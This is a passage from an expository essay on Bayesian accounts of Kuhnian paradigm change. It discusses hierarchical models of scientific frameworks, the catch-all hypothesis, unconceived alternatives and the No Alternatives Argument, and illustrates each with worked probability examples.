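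This agrees with Kuhn in several ways. A single failure is stronger evidence about the attempt than about the paradigm, so it is reasonable to blame the scientist. There is no sharp line between a puzzle and an anomaly. If a colleague thinks the problem is harder and gives each attempt only a 5 percent chance, the colleague's confidence will not fall below half until the fifty-eighth failure. The two can agree about the paradigm's record and disagree about whether it is in crisis. In practice, confidence should decline more slowly than in these calculations, because scientists with the same training tend to try the same things and their failures are not independent.

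The theory's probability must also fall, even though the model contains no rival theory. If the theory is true, the anomaly must have some explanation compatible with it, so the scientist cannot be more confident in the theory than she is that such an explanation exists. The probability the theory loses goes to the catch-all hypothesis.

Kuhn claims that scientists reject a paradigm only when they have another to accept. As Mayo explains his reasoning, someone who rejects a paradigm without a replacement has nothing left to work with and has in effect stopped doing science. This is a claim about what scientists can do, so it is compatible with their losing confidence in a paradigm before they have a replacement. Urbain Le Verrier published the anomaly in Mercury's orbit in 1859, and general relativity was not available until 1915. An astronomer in 1900 could have suspected that Newton's law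 was not quite right, and would still have used it to calculate orbits.

Bayesian reasoning also helps explain why a new rival theory matters so much. In Dorling's calculation, an anomaly barely lowers a theory's probability if no alternative can explain it, but lowers it drastically if the alternatives predict it. Salmon agreed with Kuhn that theory choice is always a comparison, partly because he saw no way to say how probable the evidence would be on the catch-all hypothesis that every theory under consideration is false. If scientists compare only definite theories, they cannot make the calculation until a rival exists.

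Kline nevertheless thinks Kuhn's rule is false. He argues that Duhem showed only that experience cannot refute a theory conclusively, and that scientists do not need conclusive refutation. If the auxiliaries are extremely probable, a failed prediction may be enough to show that the theory is false, whatever the alternatives. Judging by Dorling's numbers, the auxiliaries may have to be almost certain. The Moon's acceleration would have brought the probability of Newtonian theory below one half only if the auxiliary's prior probability had been above about 99.75 percent.

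Kline offers some cases in which he thinks this happened. In the 1830s, Brewster believed that the dark lines in sunlight appear because gases in the sun's atmosphere absorb certain colours. The Edinburgh physicist James Forbes reasoned that light from the edge of the sun passes through more of this atmosphere, so its lines should be broader and more numerous. During an eclipse in 1836 he found no difference. Forbes and other scientists, including Brewster, gave up the hypothesis, although nobody had a better one. But in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff explained the lines by absorption in the sun's atmosphere after all. Forbes's assumptions about that atmosphere were at fault, so the case shows that scientists can reject a hypothesis without having a rival, but also that they can be mistaken to do so.

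Kline accepts that Kuhn's rule was never meant for hypotheses as small as this one, so he also discusses James Clerk Maxwell's work on the kinetic theory, which explains the behaviour of gases by the motion of their molecules. The theory gave the wrong values for the heat needed to warm some gases. Maxwell tried giving the molecules increasingly complicated internal structures, and then tried to prove that no structure would work. He concluded that the theory was mistaken and beyond repair, but had no idea what could replace it. Physicists went on using the theory, and quantum theory later corrected the heat values while keeping the moving molecules.

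## Treating a paradigm as a family of theories

Like the kinetic theory, most paradigms come in many versions that make different predictions. To compare a paradigm with its rivals, a Bayesian needs a way to combine its versions' likelihoods into one.

*The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) treats a paradigm as a family of theories by arranging theories in levels. It borrows the hierarchical Bayesian model, which statisticians use to analyze data and cognitive scientists use to study how children develop intuitive theories.

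### Frameworks and their versions

Their simplest example is fitting a curve to points on a graph. The bottom level contains specific curves, such as y = 2x + 3. The level above contains types of curve, such as straight lines, parabolas and cubics. The top level contains two ways of building curves, from powers of x (polynomials) and from waves (Fourier series). Each item on an upper level "generates" theories on the level below, meaning it provides a recipe for constructing them and a prior probability for each, conditional on the recipe.

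In science, the upper levels correspond to what Henderson and colleagues call framework theories, abstract principles that determine which specific theories are worth considering. A framework theory is only part of a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, which also includes instruments and standards. One of their examples is the Central Dogma of molecular biology, which Francis Crick proposed in 1958. It held that information passes from DNA to RNA to proteins and never in the other direction, and left the molecular details to more specific theories. Biologists replaced it after they discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Similarly, naturalists once arranged all living things in a single line, the great chain of being, until Linnaeus found that a branching tree fitted the data better. They could not observe either structure directly, but they could compare how well specific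 classifications of each kind fitted the organisms.

A specific theory can have different probabilities under different frameworks. The line y = 2x + 1 is also a parabola whose x² term is zero. Someone who considers only lines has fewer alternatives to it than someone who considers all parabolas, so she will usually give it a higher prior. Henderson and colleagues think that Kuhn's incommensurability partly reflects differences of this kind. Such differences can account for only a small part of it, because these two people still agree about where the data points are and what a line is.

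Treating frameworks as recipes also helps with a problem Popper raised against Bayesians, that a theory can't be more probable than something it entails. Every line counts as a parabola, so "the true curve is a line" can't be more probable than "the true curve is a parabola". Suppose the recipe for lines has a probability of 0.6, the recipe for parabolas has a probability of 0.4, and the recipe for parabolas gives a tenth of its probability to lines. Then the probability that the true curve is a line is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64, and the probability that it is a parabola, counting lines, is 1. The recipe for lines is therefore more probable than the recipe for parabolas, even though the true curve is less likely to be a line than a parabola.

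This solution is a little awkward for curves. If the true curve is a line, it is hard to say what would make one recipe true and the other false. Rival paradigms usually don't have this problem, since the earth cannot both move and stay at rest.

### How evidence reaches the framework

A framework's likelihood is the average of its versions' likelihoods, weighted by the priors that the framework gives them. For a framework F with versions V₁, V₂ and so on,

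P(E | F) = P(V₁ | F) × P(E | V₁) + P(V₂ | F) × P(E | V₂) + …

This average is the marginal likelihood that Costa used for Uranus, where the versions were different strengths of pull from an unseen planet.

Suppose framework A has two versions and framework B has ten, with the versions within each framework weighted equally. In each framework, one version predicts a particular result with certainty and the others rule it out. If the result occurs, A has a likelihood of 1/2 and B has a likelihood of 1/10, so the odds in favour of A over B rise by a factor of 5. A gains this advantage, even though the best version of each framework fits the result equally well, because a larger share of A's probability was on the version that predicted it.

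The probabilities that a framework gives to all the possible results must add up to 1, so a framework that could fit anything cannot make any particular result very probable. Bayesians see this as a justification for Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. In an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, reproduced in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011), the physicist David MacKay wrote the marginal likelihood as the likelihood of the best-fitting version times an "Occam factor". For framework B, these are 1 and 1/10.

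Having many versions does not by itself lower B's likelihood. If all ten versions had predicted the result, B's likelihood would have been 1. Rachen (2013), in *Bayesian Classification of Astronomical Objects*, makes the same point about adjustable quantities in a theory. An extra quantity that makes no difference to the fit incurs no penalty, so he thinks it is more accurate to say that Bayesian reasoning penalizes fine tuning than that it penalizes complexity.

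Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, but only when it is opposite the sun in the sky. In Copernicus's system this has to happen, because that is when the earth overtakes Mars. In Ptolemy's system, the timing depends on how fast Mars goes round its small circle, and astronomers chose a speed that matched what they saw. *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* suggests that the important difference in such a case is how far each explanation relies on the core of the theory rather than on auxiliary hypotheses, and that a Bayesian's likelihoods will reflect this.

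Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a tenth of the speeds Ptolemy could have chosen for Mars would make it move backwards only when opposite the sun. The timing then favours Copernicus by 10 to 1. Jupiter and Saturn also move backwards only when opposite the sun. Together the three planets favour Copernicus by 1,000 to 1 if an astronomer thinks their speeds are unrelated, but still by only 10 to 1 if he expects a rule that holds for Mars to hold for the others.

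Henderson and colleagues tested their model of curve fitting on points generated from a cubic curve with random noise. They gave each type of curve the same prior probability. Straight lines were the most probable type when there were only a few points, and more complex types overtook them as points accumulated. At the top level, the wave recipe was more probable at first, but the polynomial recipe, which was correct, gradually overtook it. Either recipe can approximate any curve as closely as one likes, so the choice between them depended mainly on which could do so more simply.

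This result is relevant to Carnap's view that scientists choose a framework mostly for practical reasons, such as simplicity, and use evidence only to choose among theories within it. In the hierarchical model, a framework's simplicity affects how probable the evidence is under that framework, so simplicity and evidence are not separate considerations.

### Normal science and revolution in one model

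In a hierarchical model, every result shifts probability both among the versions within each framework, which corresponds to normal science, and among the frameworks themselves. A revolution occurs when a different framework becomes the most probable. Kuhn thought that different processes governed the two kinds of change, while Popper and the philosopher W. V. Quine thought that one process governed both. Henderson and colleagues think each side was partly right, because conditionalization works at every level but scientists can test a framework only indirectly, through the theories it generates.

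A small calculation shows how the two kinds of change can happen at different times. Suppose that a long period of normal science has reduced an old framework to a single version, which gives each of a series of results a probability of 0.4. A new framework has 1,000 equally weighted versions. One of them gives each result a probability of 0.8, and the other 999 give it 0.1. The two frameworks begin with equal priors, and the results are independent given any one version.

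| Results so far | Probability of the new framework | Probability of its best version, if the new framework is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 2% | 80% |
| 7 | 11% | over 99% |
| 10 | 51% | over 99% |
| 13 | 89% | over 99% |
| 16 | 98% | over 99% |

The early results are strong evidence against the new framework, because nearly all of its versions predict them badly. However, its supporters also learn from them which version works. Once that version has most of the framework's probability, each further result doubles the odds in the framework's favour. Six such results raise the framework's probability from 11 percent to 89 percent. Doubling the odds raises a probability of 2 percent to about 4 percent, but a probability of 50 percent to 67 percent. A steady supply of similar evidence can therefore produce a long period in which little seems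 to change, followed by a rapid switch.

This resembles Kuhn's account of new paradigms, which look worse than the established one until somebody develops them. Someone who judged the new framework after four results would have been right to think it improbable, even if it later turned out to be true.

Conversely, scientists can become confident in a framework before they know which version of it is correct. Henderson and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Vikash Mansinghka and others, in which a computer program learned how 16 variables were causally connected. Some variables were diseases and the rest were symptoms, and causes ran only from diseases to symptoms, but the program had to discover this. After only 20 examples, it gave most of its probability to the correct general pattern, although it could not yet identify any specific link. After a few more, it used the pattern to identify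 the links almost perfectly. A program that began with equal priors for all possible networks made more mistakes, such as treating one symptom as a possible cause of another.

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) found that a hierarchical model may learn general principles faster than specific facts, more slowly, or at about the same speed, depending on the task and the data. The possibility of learning general principles first matters for Kuhn's claim that early converts to a paradigm act on faith. They may have had few successful theories to point to but still had good evidence for the framework, because many of its versions did fairly well where most versions of its rival did badly.

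### The choice of weights

The 5 to 1 result in favour of framework A depended on giving B's ten versions equal weight. If B's supporters had given the successful version a weight of 0.6, B's likelihood would have been 0.6, and the result would have favoured B by 6 to 5. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty on complex frameworks depends on how the weights are distributed. The weights need not be equal, but they must not heavily favour the versions that fit the data best.

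It's hard to know whether the condition holds in a historical case. Ptolemaic astronomers never wrote down weights for all the possible arrangements of circles, and there is no single natural way to count them. A modern supporter who assigns weights after seeing the data can easily, and perhaps sincerely, decide that the successful arrangement was always the most natural one.

The same problem arises with a single adjustable number. In the 1920s, physicists who rejected general relativity could try to explain Mercury's orbit by supposing that gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton's law implies. The size of the change would determine how much extra turning of the orbit to expect. One observed figure from that debate was 41.6 seconds of arc per century, with an uncertainty of 2, while general relativity implied about 43. If the Newtonian considers every value between 0 and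 100 for this extra turning equally probable beforehand, the observation favours general relativity by about 16 to 1. If he extends the range to 1,000, it does so by about 160 to 1, even though his best estimate of how gravity weakens is the same in both cases.

*Bayesian model selection* explains that the penalty for an adjustable number depends on how wide its prior range is compared with the range the data allow. In *Sharpening Ockham's Razor On a Bayesian Strop*, Jefferys and Berger call their Bayesian treatment of the razor an objective quantification. The arithmetic is objective once someone has chosen a range, but supporters of rival paradigms may well choose different ones. In this example, general relativity is favored with either range. When two paradigms are more evenly matched, the choice of range could determine which one is favored.

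### Checking a framework without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, think this sensitivity is one of several reasons not to use posterior probabilities to choose between theories at all. In their own work, they constantly use Bayesian methods to draw conclusions within a model, such as estimating how income affects voting, but they evaluate the model itself by checking it against the data.

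In a typical check, the statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one, and looks for differences between the real data and the simulations. For example, Gelman and his colleagues first modelled American voting by assuming that richer people were more likely to vote Republican to the same degree in every state. When graphs showed that this did not fit, they let the effect of income vary between states and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

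Gelman and Shalizi see a parallel with Kuhn. Bayesian updating within a model takes the model's assumptions for granted, as normal science does, and a failed model check is like an anomaly. Because a model can fail a check even when there is no rival model, checking fits Kuhn's account of crisis better than a method that only compares frameworks.

They also criticize Salmon's proposal directly, arguing that a paradigm is compatible with too wide a range of theories for a posterior probability to be much use, and that priors favoring simplicity are hard or impossible to construct in practice. They also object that such priors would have to exist before anyone had thought of the paradigm. The hierarchical model partly addresses the complaint about simplicity, because simpler frameworks can gain from the averaging even if they start with no higher prior. It also provides a likelihood for a paradigm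 with many versions, though that likelihood is only as reliable as the weights.

They also object that Bayesian updating assumes that one of the theories under consideration is true. In social science, they say, every model is false and everyone knows it. When all the candidates are false, the posterior usually concentrates on those closest to the data, as measured by likelihood. These may not give the best predictions, and if several are equally close, the posterior may go back and forth between them forever. A historian who calculates that Newtonian theory had a probability of 0.9 in 1850 may therefore be measuring how well it compared with its rivals, rather than how likely it was to be true.

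Rachen offers a way to measure a paradigm's trouble within the Bayesian framework. He designed a method for sorting astronomical objects into known classes, and wanted it to flag objects that belong to none of them. For such an object, the probability of its data averaged over all the classes is very low. He calls the negative logarithm of this probability the counter-evidence. He suggests that a paradigm is in decline if its average counter-evidence rises over time, whether because of anomalies or because of the fine tuning scientists use to deal with them. But any sufficiently detailed data set has a low probability, even if the theory is true. In a catalogue, one can compare an odd object with thousands of ordinary ones. For a paradigm, one would need some other standard of what is normal, which Gelman and Shalizi's simulations can provide.

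Model checking is less helpful once there are two serious paradigms. Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems would both have failed a strict check, since neither matched the best observations, but astronomers still had to choose between them. Gelman and Shalizi usually prefer to build a larger model that includes both candidates as special cases, and Gelman told MacKay that he almost always wishes his model were bigger. This works for models of voters, who may care both about how close a party's position is to theirs and about whether it leans in the same direction. A compromise between a moving and a stationary earth is hard to imagine, and Tycho's system, which came closest, was a third rival rather than a model that contained the other two. Gelman and Shalizi are themselves cautious about the comparison, noting that Kuhn would have regarded most of the changes they make to their models as puzzle-solving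 within a single paradigm.

### Where the hierarchy stops

Henderson and colleagues admit that their model requires a fixed hierarchy. The highest-level options and the rules for generating theories must be in place from the start, but the lower-level theories don't need to be listed individually, since the rules can generate infinitely many of them. The model can therefore describe a change from waves to polynomials, but not the invention of a third way to build curves. They reply that completely new frameworks may be rare, because detailed studies of supposed examples usually find that earlier frameworks played a major role.

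It is also unclear which level of the hierarchy is the paradigm. If the paradigm is the type of curve, moving from lines to cubics is a revolution, but if it is the top level, the same move is normal science. Gelman and Shalizi describe the temptation to define paradigms so broadly that astronomy has had only one since ancient Mesopotamia, or so narrowly that any conceptual change is a revolution. They think there is some truth in both, and that small revolutions occur at every scale, sometimes several times in an afternoon's work on a statistical problem. Kuhn also allowed for revolutions among a couple of dozen specialists. A hierarchical model can accommodate these small revolutions by adding levels, but it doesn't explain what is special about the large ones that made Kuhn's book famous.

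### Paradigm shifts as jumps in a posterior

Henderson and colleagues model a single reasoner, but in *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science*, Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues (2024) treat the whole scientific community as carrying out Bayesian inference. They extend predictive coding, the theory that the brain works by reducing the errors in its predictions, to groups that share a language or a scientific literature.

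The model is based on a naming game. One player chooses a name for an object according to her own beliefs and proposes it to the other player, who compares it with the name he currently uses. If the new name fits his beliefs at least as well, he accepts it. If it fits only half as well, he accepts it with a probability of one half. Earlier mathematical work showed that, under certain conditions, the names they settle on over many rounds are samples from the posterior that a single person would have after seeing both players' observations, even though neither player has to see the other's.

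That result is mathematical, but its application to science is an analogy. Taniguchi and colleagues compare the proposer to a scientist who submits a paper and the other player to a reviewer. The result carries over only if reviewers accept papers with roughly the right probabilities, which Taniguchi and colleagues assume but do not test. It also requires that every theory has some chance of being proposed, so the community will miss any theory that nobody would think of.

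Taniguchi and colleagues base their account of revolutions on singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give the same predictions. Watanabe showed that, as data accumulate, the posterior for such a model can jump from one region of settings to another rather than move smoothly. Taniguchi and colleagues identify gradual updating with normal science and the jumps with paradigm shifts. The mathematics doesn't show that scientists' ideas have the structure of a singular model, or that a jump in individual scientists' ideas would spread to the published literature. They say only that such a jump "may lead to a paradigm shift". A fast switch also doesn't require a jump of this kind, since ordinary conditionalization produced a fast switch in the table above.

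Taniguchi and colleagues also claim that the jumps make progress possible between incommensurable paradigms. They argue that a jump is rational even if the paradigms share no concepts or standards, because it improves the community's posterior and therefore its predictions. But this assumes that both paradigms' predictions can be judged against the same observations, and Kuhn doubted that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution always share such observations. Their own naming game also suggests a difficulty, since two players with very different beliefs will reject nearly everything the other proposes and reach agreement very slowly. They raise this as a problem for human and AI scientists working together, but it applies equally to supporters of rival paradigms.

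## The probability that the right theory has not been thought of

To calculate a theory's probability, a Bayesian needs a list of rival theories of which exactly one is true. Scientists rarely have such a list. In 1600 astronomers could choose between the systems of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho, but Salmon points out that these were not the only logical possibilities. All three were wrong. They built the planets' paths out of circles, and Kepler announced in 1609 that the planets move in ellipses.

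The catch-all, the hypothesis that every theory on the list is false, receives the probability not assigned to those theories. Shimony advised giving it a fairly high prior because the right theory had often been one that nobody had yet thought of.

This record gives some basis for the catch-all's prior, but its likelihood is much harder to estimate. The catch-all is the hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody is seriously considering, and perhaps one nobody has imagined, so it makes no predictions of its own. Its likelihood is the average of those theories' likelihoods, weighted by their priors. The marginal likelihood of a paradigm with many versions is a similar average, but nobody can list the theories in the catch-all. Some of them may entail the evidence, but Salmon notes that this doesn't settle the average. He called the likelihood "totally intractable", since estimating it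 would mean guessing the future history of science.

The guess can matter a great deal. Suppose that theory 1 has a prior of 0.5, theory 2 has 0.3 and the catch-all has 0.2, and that the evidence has a likelihood of 0.2 on theory 1 and 0.1 on theory 2. Here are the posteriors for two guesses about the catch-all:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 0.01 | Posterior if it is 0.9 |
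|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Theory 2 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Catch-all | 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.58 |

Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.10 for theory 1 and 0.03 for theory 2 in both cases. The catch-all adds 0.002 to the total in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so the posterior probability of theory 1 is 0.10/0.132, or about 0.76, in the first case and 0.10/0.31, or about 0.32, in the second. Whether the same evidence makes theory 1 probably true or probably false therefore depends on the catch-all's contribution, which nobody knows how to estimate.

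Leaving the catch-all out of the calculation does not help. Theory 1's final probability would then be 0.10/0.13, or 0.77, the same as if the catch-all had a likelihood of zero. Nineteenth-century physicists did something like this when they compared the wave and corpuscular theories of light without asking how probable the evidence would be if both were false. Salmon thought this tempting but illegitimate.

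A scientist might instead try to estimate P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, directly. Salmon considered asking people who know no optics, who would think a bright spot in the middle of a round shadow very unlikely. When he showed the spot to an introductory class, one student examined the ball bearing that cast the shadow because he suspected it had a hole through it. But a physicist assessing the wave theory can't use a novice's estimate. If she gives the theory a prior of 0.5 and it entails the spot, her probability for the spot must be at least 0.5. How much higher it should be depends on how probable the spot is if the wave theory is false, so she still has to estimate the probability of the evidence under the catch-all.

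Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, propose an "open-minded" Bayesianism in which the catch-all has a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. If its likelihood in the example could be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior probability of theory 1 is between 0.30 and 0.77. Giving a range is more honest than choosing a number, but the range for theory 1 can widen as evidence accumulates. Suppose a second, independent result has the same likelihoods on the two theories as the first. If the probability of both results on the catch-all could again be anything from 0 to 1, the posterior probability of theory 1 is between 0.09 and 0.87.

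A scientist can usually narrow the range a little. If the evidence is a precise measurement, the theories no one has thought of presumably predict different values, so their average likelihood should be low. A likelihood of 0.9 is more reasonable for a yes-or-no result that surprises only people who accept one of the existing theories.

### Comparing only the theories in hand

Salmon's remedy was to compare theories only with their rivals instead of estimating how probable each one is. The catch-all cancels out in the odds form of Bayes's theorem, so theory 1 is ahead of theory 2 by 10 to 3 in both columns of the table. If there are more than two serious theories, scientists can compare them in pairs.

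However, a ratio of 10 to 3 does not show whether either theory is probably true. Salmon accepted this limitation, writing that his formulas compare the present merits of existing theories and do not predict the chances that one of them will be part of "completed science".

This is a serious limitation in a crisis, when scientists have reason to suspect that all their theories are poor. Suppose that theory 1 and theory 2 have their original priors, and that an experiment gives a result with a probability of only 0.001 on each. The odds between them stay at 5 to 3, so someone who looked only at the odds would see no change. But if the result has a probability of 0.1 on the catch-all, the probability that both theories are false rises from 20 percent to 96 percent.

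Salmon seems to have wanted to say more than his remedy allows. He remarked that, with hindsight, the catch-all "was looking very strong" in Brewster's day, when neither theory of light could explain the dark absorption lines. Physicists at the time would have needed some view about how probable the lines were if both theories were false to reach that conclusion.

Physicists in the 1830s could perhaps have had a rough estimate of this probability. They had no way to put a number on it, but they could reasonably have thought that some unknown theory would probably account for the lines better than either existing theory. Scientists who lose confidence in a paradigm before they have a replacement must be making a judgement of this kind. Salmon was right that they cannot make it precisely, but it doesn't follow that they shouldn't make it.

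### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford has argued that history gives scientists good reason to take the catch-all seriously. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, traces the concern to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes explain all the known facts, and that there are probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Duhem had a similar concern about light. In geometry, if one of two contradictory theorems is false, the other must be true, but an experiment that showed that light is not a stream of particles would not prove that it is a wave, because light might be something nobody has imagined.

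Stanford's argument concerns rivals that working scientists would take seriously and that the evidence available at the time supports equally well, though later evidence may favour one of them. It does not rely on artificial rivals, which are easy to produce. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points on a graph, and Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant speed in one direction. Dellsén explains in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals* that a recipe for generating rivals proves too much, since it would also cast doubt on beliefs about objects that people can see and touch.

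According to Votsis's review of Stanford's book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of theories that the evidence of their day supported about as well as the theories they accepted. For instance, Fresnel's wave theory was extremely successful, but within a few decades physicists had what was arguably a better theory of light. Stanford infers, in an argument he calls the New Induction, that today's theories about the fundamental constituents of nature probably have unconceived rivals of this kind too.

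If an unconceived rival is as probable as the accepted theory, the accepted theory cannot have a probability above one half. But a rival can fit the evidence equally well and still be much less probable, because its prior may be lower. So a Bayesian who accepts Stanford's history should increase the catch-all's prior, but she can't determine by how much from the history alone.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, discusses the argument as a combination of two familiar challenges and suggests that it is a red herring. The first challenge is that evidence can fit more than one theory. The second, the pessimistic induction, is that most successful past theories turned out to be false, so present ones probably will too. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record of science*, replies that the argument provides something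 the pessimistic induction lacks, an explanation of why science goes wrong when it does. Magnus seems right. Scientists can reason well about the theories they have and still choose a false one because the true one is not among them.

*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that nobody has defined precisely what makes an unconceived alternative relevant. In *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, Stanford (2009) writes that Sherri Roush independently concluded that scientists' inability to consider all the serious alternatives is the greatest challenge to scientific realism, but that he and Roush disagree considerably about the range of this problem.

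### How good was the search?

Dellsén accepts that some theories probably have undiscovered rivals, but argues that others probably don't. His reasoning starts from the idea that absence of evidence can be evidence of absence. A person who has never seen a pink elephant has some evidence that there are none. This evidence is stronger the more likely she would have been to see one if they existed.

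In a hypothetical group of 100 successful theories, 80 have a serious rival that fits the evidence equally well and 20 do not. If scientists find a rival in 90 percent of the cases where one exists, they will find rivals to 72 of the 80 theories and miss the other 8. That leaves 28 theories with no known rival, and 20 of these really have none. So a theory with no known rival has about a 71 percent chance of having no rival, even though most theories in the group have one.

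In general, if p is the proportion of theories that have no such rival and s is the chance of finding a rival when one exists, the probability that a theory with no known rival really has none is

1 / (1 + (1 − s) × (1/p − 1))

If s is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the figure falls from 71 percent to 33 percent. Dellsén suggests that the chance of finding a rival depends on how difficult the subject is to think about, how willing scientists are to consider other approaches, how many scientists there are, how skilled they are, and how long they have had the theory. He thinks many current theories do better on these measures than the discarded theories in Stanford's examples, which would make Stanford's induction weak when applied to them.

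This reply works well for some theories, but less well for the ones Kuhn wrote about. Many capable physicists worked with Newton's theory of gravity for more than two centuries before Einstein produced general relativity. Dellsén concedes that rival theories may be harder to find in subjects that require radically unfamiliar ways of thinking.

Kuhn's account of normal science also suggests that when a theory has gone a long time without rivals, scientists may not have looked hard for them, because researchers who take their paradigm for granted have little reason to seek a replacement. Dellsén tends to side with those who think that scientists do look for alternatives, but he grants some dogmatism for the sake of argument. In a crisis more scientists start looking, so a failure to find a rival is stronger evidence that there is none, but by then the anomalies have made the old theory less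 probable.

### The no alternatives argument

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) proved a general result about failed searches for alternative theories. They were interested in fields where direct evidence is scarce. For example, present experiments are far from able to detect the characteristic effects of string theory, a proposed theory of fundamental physics, and palaeontologists depend on whatever fossils they happen to find. Scientists in such fields sometimes trust a theory partly because they have tried hard to find an alternative and failed. Particle physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass. From the 1980s on, they strongly believed that nothing else could account for the data, so they expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some version of it, though they weren't confident in any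 one version.

The failed search is not something that the theory itself predicts. Dawid and colleagues connect the two through the number of possible alternatives. If there are few alternatives, scientists are more likely to find none. If there are few, the theory they have is also more likely to be right. ("Right" here means consistent with all past and future observations, which is a weaker requirement than being true.)

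An alternative has to satisfy certain theoretical constraints, agree with existing data and make distinguishable predictions about some future experiments. Theories that differ only in the value of a constant count as one, as do theories that make all the same predictions. Without such rules, the number of alternatives would always be infinite.

The proof uses five assumptions:

- Given the number of alternatives, the failed search has no further bearing on whether the theory is right.
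- The number of alternatives is independent of how difficult the problem is.
- Extra alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and extra difficulty never makes it less likely.
- Extra alternatives never make the theory more likely to be right.
- There are at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller of which makes both a failed search and the theory's being right more likely.

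It follows that a failed search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory is right. This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided she isn't certain that there are.

Suppose the theory has either no alternatives or nine, with equal probability. It has a 0.9 chance of being right if there are none and a 0.1 chance if there are nine, so its prior probability is 0.5. A search for alternatives is certain to fail if there are none and has a 0.4 chance of failing if there are nine. After a failed search, the probability that there are no alternatives is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and the probability that the theory is right rises to about 0.67.

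Now suppose the problem is so hard that scientists would fail 95 percent of the time even if there were nine alternatives to find. A failed search then raises the theory's probability only from 50 to 51 percent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. A failed search is evidence that there are few alternatives, but also that the problem is too hard for current science, and it may support the second conclusion more strongly. If someone thinks the two levels of difficulty in the example are equally likely, a failed search raises the probability that the theory is right from 50 to about 58 percent. It raises the probability that the problem is the harder one by the same amount.

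The prior for the number of alternatives matters just as much. If a sceptic in the easier case assigns a probability of only 0.01 to there being no alternatives, the theory's probability rises from about 0.11 to 0.12. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objects on these grounds that the theorem can't support string theory in the way Dawid wants. The theorem shows that a failed search for alternatives gives a theory some support, but doesn't guarantee that the support is more than negligible. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, answers that the priors needed for significant support are plausible in a successful research field.

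Dawid and colleagues had already sketched a way to find such priors. If scientists in a research programme have repeatedly found theories that went on to make correct predictions, those theories probably had few alternatives, since otherwise the scientists would have been lucky to choose the right one so often. A new theory in the same programme may then have few alternatives too. Like Salmon's proposal for priors, their method relies on finding past theories that are similar enough to the new one. It is least helpful in a revolution, when scientists disagree about whether the old programme's successes are a guide to how new theories will do.

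van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, rejects the assumption that a theory's probability depends on the number of its alternatives. He argues that scientists do not pick theories like lottery tickets, so it is unclear why a theory should be less probable with a million alternatives than with a hundred. In his view, anyone who defends the assumption must either give all the alternatives equal probability, which is hard to justify for theories nobody has thought of, or treat scientists' choice of the theory as evidence for it. The second option assumes what Dawid and colleagues set out to prove, that something other than empirical evidence can support a theory.

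Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample, which is less convincing. Ten theories start with a probability of 0.1 each, and a background hypothesis is true exactly when one of the first five is true. If scientists rule out the first theory, each of the other nine should rise to 1/9. Van Basshuysen argues that the background hypothesis has become less probable, and that this should count against the four remaining theories that imply it. But it became less probable only because the first theory was ruled out, so he is counting the same information twice. His broader objection still holds, because the reason for ruling out one theory may also be a reason to doubt another. A measurement that refutes one particle theory of light could make the other particle theories less probable, even though they have one fewer rival.

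The result of a search also depends on what scientists will count as an alternative. De Baerdemaeker and Dawid (2022) discuss a small group of physicists who defend Modified Newtonian Dynamics, which changes Newton's laws, against the standard model of cosmology, which relies on dark matter. They interpret part of this defence as a no alternatives argument. They find the argument unconvincing because it relies on requirements about falsifiability or explanation and lacks a sufficient epistemic foundation.

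Dawid and colleagues let the scientific community decide what counts as a distinct theory, but their constraints on alternatives also need a source. In Kuhn's account, a community gets many of its standards from its paradigm. An astronomer in 1500 who required every alternative to agree with Aristotle's physics would have excluded a moving earth from the start. Salmon notes that all competent physicists in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries believed that space obeys Euclid's geometry. They would not have found general relativity without giving up that belief, however long they searched for an alternative to Newton's theory of gravity.

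## Updating when a new theory appears

Physicists who first heard of general relativity in 1915 had to decide how probable it was. They could not do this by conditionalization, which only revises the probabilities of theories that a person already has in mind. The philosopher John Earman held that changes in what scientists consider possible make an episode a scientific revolution. He argued this in chapter 8 of *Bayes or Bust?* (1992) and in *Carnap, Kuhn, and the Philosophy of Scientific Methodology* (1993).

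### Earman's two kinds of revolution

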